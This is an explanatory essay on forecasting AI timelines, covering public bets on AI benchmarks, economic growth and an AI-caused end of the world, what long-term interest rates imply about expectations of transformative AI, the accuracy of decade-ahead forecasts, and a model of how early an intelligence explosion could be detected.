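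The mathematics test was the first that AI passed. When Barnett made the offer, the best published score on MATH was 6.9%, but it came from a version of GPT-2, which was already old. A much better result came out within months. Barnett downloaded the problems only after that, and found that some were simple enough for an ordinary mathematics program. He lowered his estimate of his chance of winning the 2026 bet to about 50%. He conceded in March 2023, almost three years before the deadline, and Besiroglu conceded that December. About three years after the offer, AI had passed all the academic benchmarks on the list, but the dishwashing robot and the reliable Tesla had still not arrived.

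One reader thought Barnett should now accept the post's claim of three to seven years. Barnett refused, because he had never thought passing these tests would mean AI was about to transform the world. His median date for AI that scores very highly on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025, while his median for AI that radically changes the human condition had moved from about 2070 to 2047. He attributed the long gap between the two dates to possible delays such as regulation and war.

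The milestones were therefore a poor test of which side was right. Someone who expected AI to transform the world in 2047 could have expected most of them by 2026. But Barnett hadn't expected them so soon, and a forecaster whose dates for most of the early steps were too late should suspect that his dates for the later ones are too. It was reasonable for him to move his median 23 years earlier.

### What do the odds of a bet reveal?

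Two people took up the offer. Tomás B. bet $500 against $500 on the 2026 deadline, and Nathan Helm-Burger bet $1,500 against $500 on the 2030 one. At Helm-Burger's odds, Barnett and Besiroglu would profit on average if they had more than a 25% chance of winning. Barnett said at the time that he expected to lose. Several readers pointed out that the bet therefore didn't contradict the post it was answering. Someone could give dangerous AI a 30% chance by 2029 and still think Barnett and Besiroglu's side was worth taking.

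One reader suspected that so few people accepted because they didn't believe in short timelines. The terms could also explain it. Helm-Burger stood to gain $500 by risking $1,500 for nearly eight years, a return of less than 4% a year, and a critic noted that an index fund has a higher expected return. And if AI turned out to be catastrophic, the winnings would be worthless. Another critic objected that the winner of a bet gets credit only when it pays out, which may be too late for anyone to act on the result.

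In *Tamay's Shortform* (2022), Besiroglu suggested a way to settle bets on distant events early. Five years after making a bet, two people each privately report their current odds to an intermediary. They then settle according to how far the average of their reports has moved from the odds they first agreed on. To discourage lying, each must accept further bets at the odds they report.

Suppose Fiona and Hugo agree on odds of 30% with $1,000 at stake. Five years later she reports 60% and he reports 20%. The average is 40%, ten points above the agreed odds, so he pays her $100. But they may have held these views from the start, in which case he pays her although neither has changed their mind. When a reader raised this problem, Besiroglu replied that in any bet the person who gets better odds can expect to gain more. That is true, but it means we can learn little from the payment about which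 forecast the evidence has favoured.

A more recent bet uses an official statistic and larger stakes. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet that American output per person, adjusted for inflation, would rise by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. The terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) measure the rise from the previous peak, so a recovery from a recession doesn't count. They also exclude AI systems from the population, in case official statistics ever include them. The three staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. According to the document, these odds imply a 20% chance of such growth by the deadline, or a chance of about 3% each year.

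That figure assumes that a dollar is worth the same whoever wins. If growth is explosive, people will be much richer and an extra dollar will probably matter less to them. If v is the value of a dollar in that case compared with its value otherwise, the bet is fair to the fast-growth side when its chance of winning is

p = 1/(1 + 4v)

This gives 20% when v is 1 and 33% when v is one half. Someone who bets on fast growth for the money may therefore think it much more likely than the odds imply. MacAskill avoids part of the problem by sending any winnings to charity, though the charity may also have less use for money by then.

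### How to bet on the end of the world

A person who bets that the world will end can't collect after winning, so the economist Bryan Caplan pays such people in advance. In January 2017 he gave Eliezer Yudkowsky $100. Under the terms published in Caplan (2017), Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world before 1 January 2030. The world counts as not having ended if any biological humans are still alive on the surface of the Earth.

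Doubling the money in thirteen years is a return of about 5.5% a year. Suppose Yudkowsky values later money less at a rate of r a year, for reasons other than the world's ending. The bet is fair to him if the probability p that the world ends in time satisfies

1 − p = (1 + r)¹³ / 2

| Yudkowsky's yearly discount rate | Probability of the end by 2030 at which the bet is fair | Equivalent yearly hazard |
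|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 5.2% |
| 2% | 35% | 3.3% |
| 4% | 17% | 1.4% |
| 5.5% | 0% | 0% |

These probabilities are weak evidence of what Yudkowsky believed. The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody would have to repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. If Yudkowsky could have borrowed from a bank at 3% above inflation, that would have been a better deal, however likely he thought the end was. Caplan described the bet as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. Another reader thought the greatest uncertainty was whether both men would remember to settle in 2030.

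Yudkowsky also bet because he hoped to use Caplan's luck to keep the world going until 2030. He had lost two large bets in 2016, while Caplan had never lost one. He warned readers not to take the bet as a firm statement of his views. Caplan has since made a similar bet with Greg Colbourn, described in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*. Caplan paid $250 and expects $500 back. Colbourn accepted the same doubling with less time before the 2030 deadline, so he is paying a higher yearly rate than Yudkowsky.

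Caplan has also bet against Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, who thinks AI may change the world economy dramatically but doesn't know whether for better or worse. According to *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if such a change has plausibly happened by the end of 2044, and he agreed to let Caplan decide what is plausible.

### Do interest rates contain a forecast?

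The right-hand column of the table also applies to lenders in general. If they see a 3.3% chance each year that the world will end, they will want about 3.3 percentage points more interest to make lending worthwhile. Expecting a boom has a similar effect, because people who will soon be rich have less reason to save and more reason to borrow. In a simple version of the standard theory, the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) is roughly

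r = δ + θg + h

where δ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption, θ measures how much less an extra dollar matters to them as they get richer, and h is the yearly chance of extinction. If δ is 1%, θ is 1 and growth is 2%, the rate is 3%. Raising growth to 15% makes it 16%, and adding a 5% hazard instead makes it 8%.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) use long-term real interest rates to test AI timelines in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*. These rates should rise if investors expect transformative AI soon, whether they expect it to enrich people or kill them. In an earlier version of the argument, Chow and colleagues noted that real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

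This test is better at detecting short timelines than long ones. Investors who gave extinction a 25% chance within ten years would want about 2.9 extra percentage points of interest on a ten-year bond. If they gave it the same chance within thirty years, they would want only about one extra point on a thirty-year bond, which an investor could easily mistake for the effect of government borrowing.

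Critics doubt that the theory describes how people would behave. One argued that people who expect disaster don't usually borrow and spend, because it makes more sense to plan for the futures in which they survive. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" can mean different things. For example, someone who expects AI to lengthen their life may save more rather than less. People may also save because they expect wealth to matter more once AI has arrived. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that accept lower returns on capital for this reason, but finds that interest rates still rise well before AI arrives.

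The best evidence so far points the other way. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) examined US government bond yields around 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell and stayed lower for weeks, including those on inflation-protected bonds, which directly measure real rates. The falls were largest around releases that forecasters treated as good news about AI progress.

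Andrews and Farboodi think investors may be taking transformative AI seriously. Under the simple theory, however, a fall in bond yields should mean that investors had become less optimistic about growth. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, doubt that this fully explains the fall. Yields may also fall because AI news makes the future seem more uncertain, which leads people to save more in safe bonds.

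Real yields nevertheless rose a long way in 2026. That summer DoubleLine's *The parallel rise in real and nominal yields* (2026) put the yield on thirty-year inflation-protected bonds at close to 3%, the highest since the global financial crisis. A Reuters columnist suggested that bond markets might finally be taking account of AI companies' spending plans, though oil prices were also pushing inflation up. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) quote a central banker's view that AI would raise interest rates by increasing businesses' demand for capital. That could happen even if nobody expected AI to transform anything, because companies have to borrow to build data centres whether or not the investment pays off.

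Other causes could explain much of the rise. In *Why have far-forward nominal Treasury rates increased so much*, Covitz and Engstrom (2026) studied the interest rates that markets expect nine to ten years ahead, before subtracting inflation. These rates had risen more in five years than at any time since the late 1970s and early 1980s, an increase they attribute to the return of old risks.

Interest rates therefore can't yet settle an argument about AI timelines. Andrews and Farboodi's evidence is more informative than the general rise in yields, because comparing yields just before and after a release removes many other influences. But if good news about AI can lower yields, the low yields of 2023 were only weak evidence that AI was far away, and the higher yields of 2026 are only weak evidence that it is close.

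### How accurate are forecasts ten years ahead?

Past forecasts might show how much to trust any of these dates, but very few are good enough to check. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* looked for collections of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found it hard to learn much from them. Many were too vague. In 1964, forecasters said that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use at some point between 1971 and 1991. Whether they were right depends on whether "wide" means thousands of people or billions.

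Even the precise forecasts rarely came with probabilities, so nobody can tell whether a forecaster who was right half the time was overconfident. Readers also usually can't compare the forecasts with a simple method such as extending a trend. Sometimes the statistic needed to check a forecast no longer exists. MacAskill and Moll agreed to appoint an arbiter if the government stops publishing the statistic they need.

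Philip Tetlock's studies of political experts avoid most of these problems, and some of his questions were about events up to 25 years ahead. But when he published his main results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year questions had come due, and none of the 25-year ones. His "long-term" results mostly covered three to five years. Accuracy declined less than people often suggest when they cite these results as showing that experts do no better than chance after five years. His later tournaments, which identified the superforecasters, mostly used questions about the next one to six months.

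In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population data and found that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The curve required population growth to keep accelerating, so the slowdown that began within about a decade revealed the flaw long before that date.

### Could anyone see an intelligence explosion coming?

The same kind of curve appears again in theories of recursive self-improvement, in which, mathematically, progress can accelerate to infinity at a definite date. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (October 2026), Li, Gao and colleagues ask how early an observer could distinguish such growth from steady exponential progress. They stress that the paper's numbers are illustrations, not forecasts.

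In the model, improvements arrive at random times, and each multiplies an AI's capability by the same factor. The more capable the AI, the faster the next improvement tends to arrive. With the illustrative settings, an improvement that doubles capability makes the next one arrive about 31% faster. The observer records how long each improvement takes and adds up logarithmic scores for two theories, one in which the rate is constant and one in which it accelerates. Fiona and Hugo used the same method.

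If ℓ is the increase in the logarithm of the arrival rate with each improvement, and the observer accepts a 5% chance of error either way, the number of improvements needed is roughly

n = 3.19 / ℓ^(2/3)

This is most accurate when ℓ is small. The table applies the model to progress that starts at about one doubling every four and a half months.

| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average time from start to explosion | Average time left when the observer can tell |
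|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 130 | 17 months | 10 months |
| 10% | about 30 | 17 months | 6 months |
| 100% | 9 | 19 months | under 2 months |

An explosion made of many small improvements gives more warning because observers have more data early on. If progress comes in a few large jumps, most of the time has passed before the pattern becomes clear. None of these warnings would be long enough for a precaution that takes five years.

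Real observers would do worse than the model's observer, who sees every improvement at the exact moment it arrives and knows the starting rate and how strong the acceleration would be. Li and colleagues suggest, but don't prove, that an observer who didn't know the starting rate would need about 1.6 times as many improvements. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily weak, no fixed number would be enough. Outsiders also see product releases and company statistics instead of improvements. For example, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its coding agents ran for 3.1 workdays for each human workday, but that figure doesn't measure how much useful research they did. But a real observer may have evidence that the model leaves out, such as a company's own account of what its AI can do.

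Knowing that an explosion had begun would not be enough to predict its date. In the model, uncertainty about the time remaining shrinks only in proportion to that time, so a forecast made a month before the end is as imprecise, relative to the wait, as one made a year before. Uncertainty about the strength of the feedback matters even more. Li and colleagues tried a range of values based on a published estimate, which gave a 74% chance that the feedback was strong enough for an explosion. In those cases, the median wait was 17 months but the average was infinite, with a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7% chance of waiting more than ten.

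The infinite end point also disappears if each improvement takes a fixed time to deploy, however short, but progress can still be extremely fast. With a three-month delay, the logarithm of capability eventually doubles about every six months. At that rate, an AI whose capability had grown a thousandfold would reach a millionfold increase six months later and a trillionfold increase six months after that.
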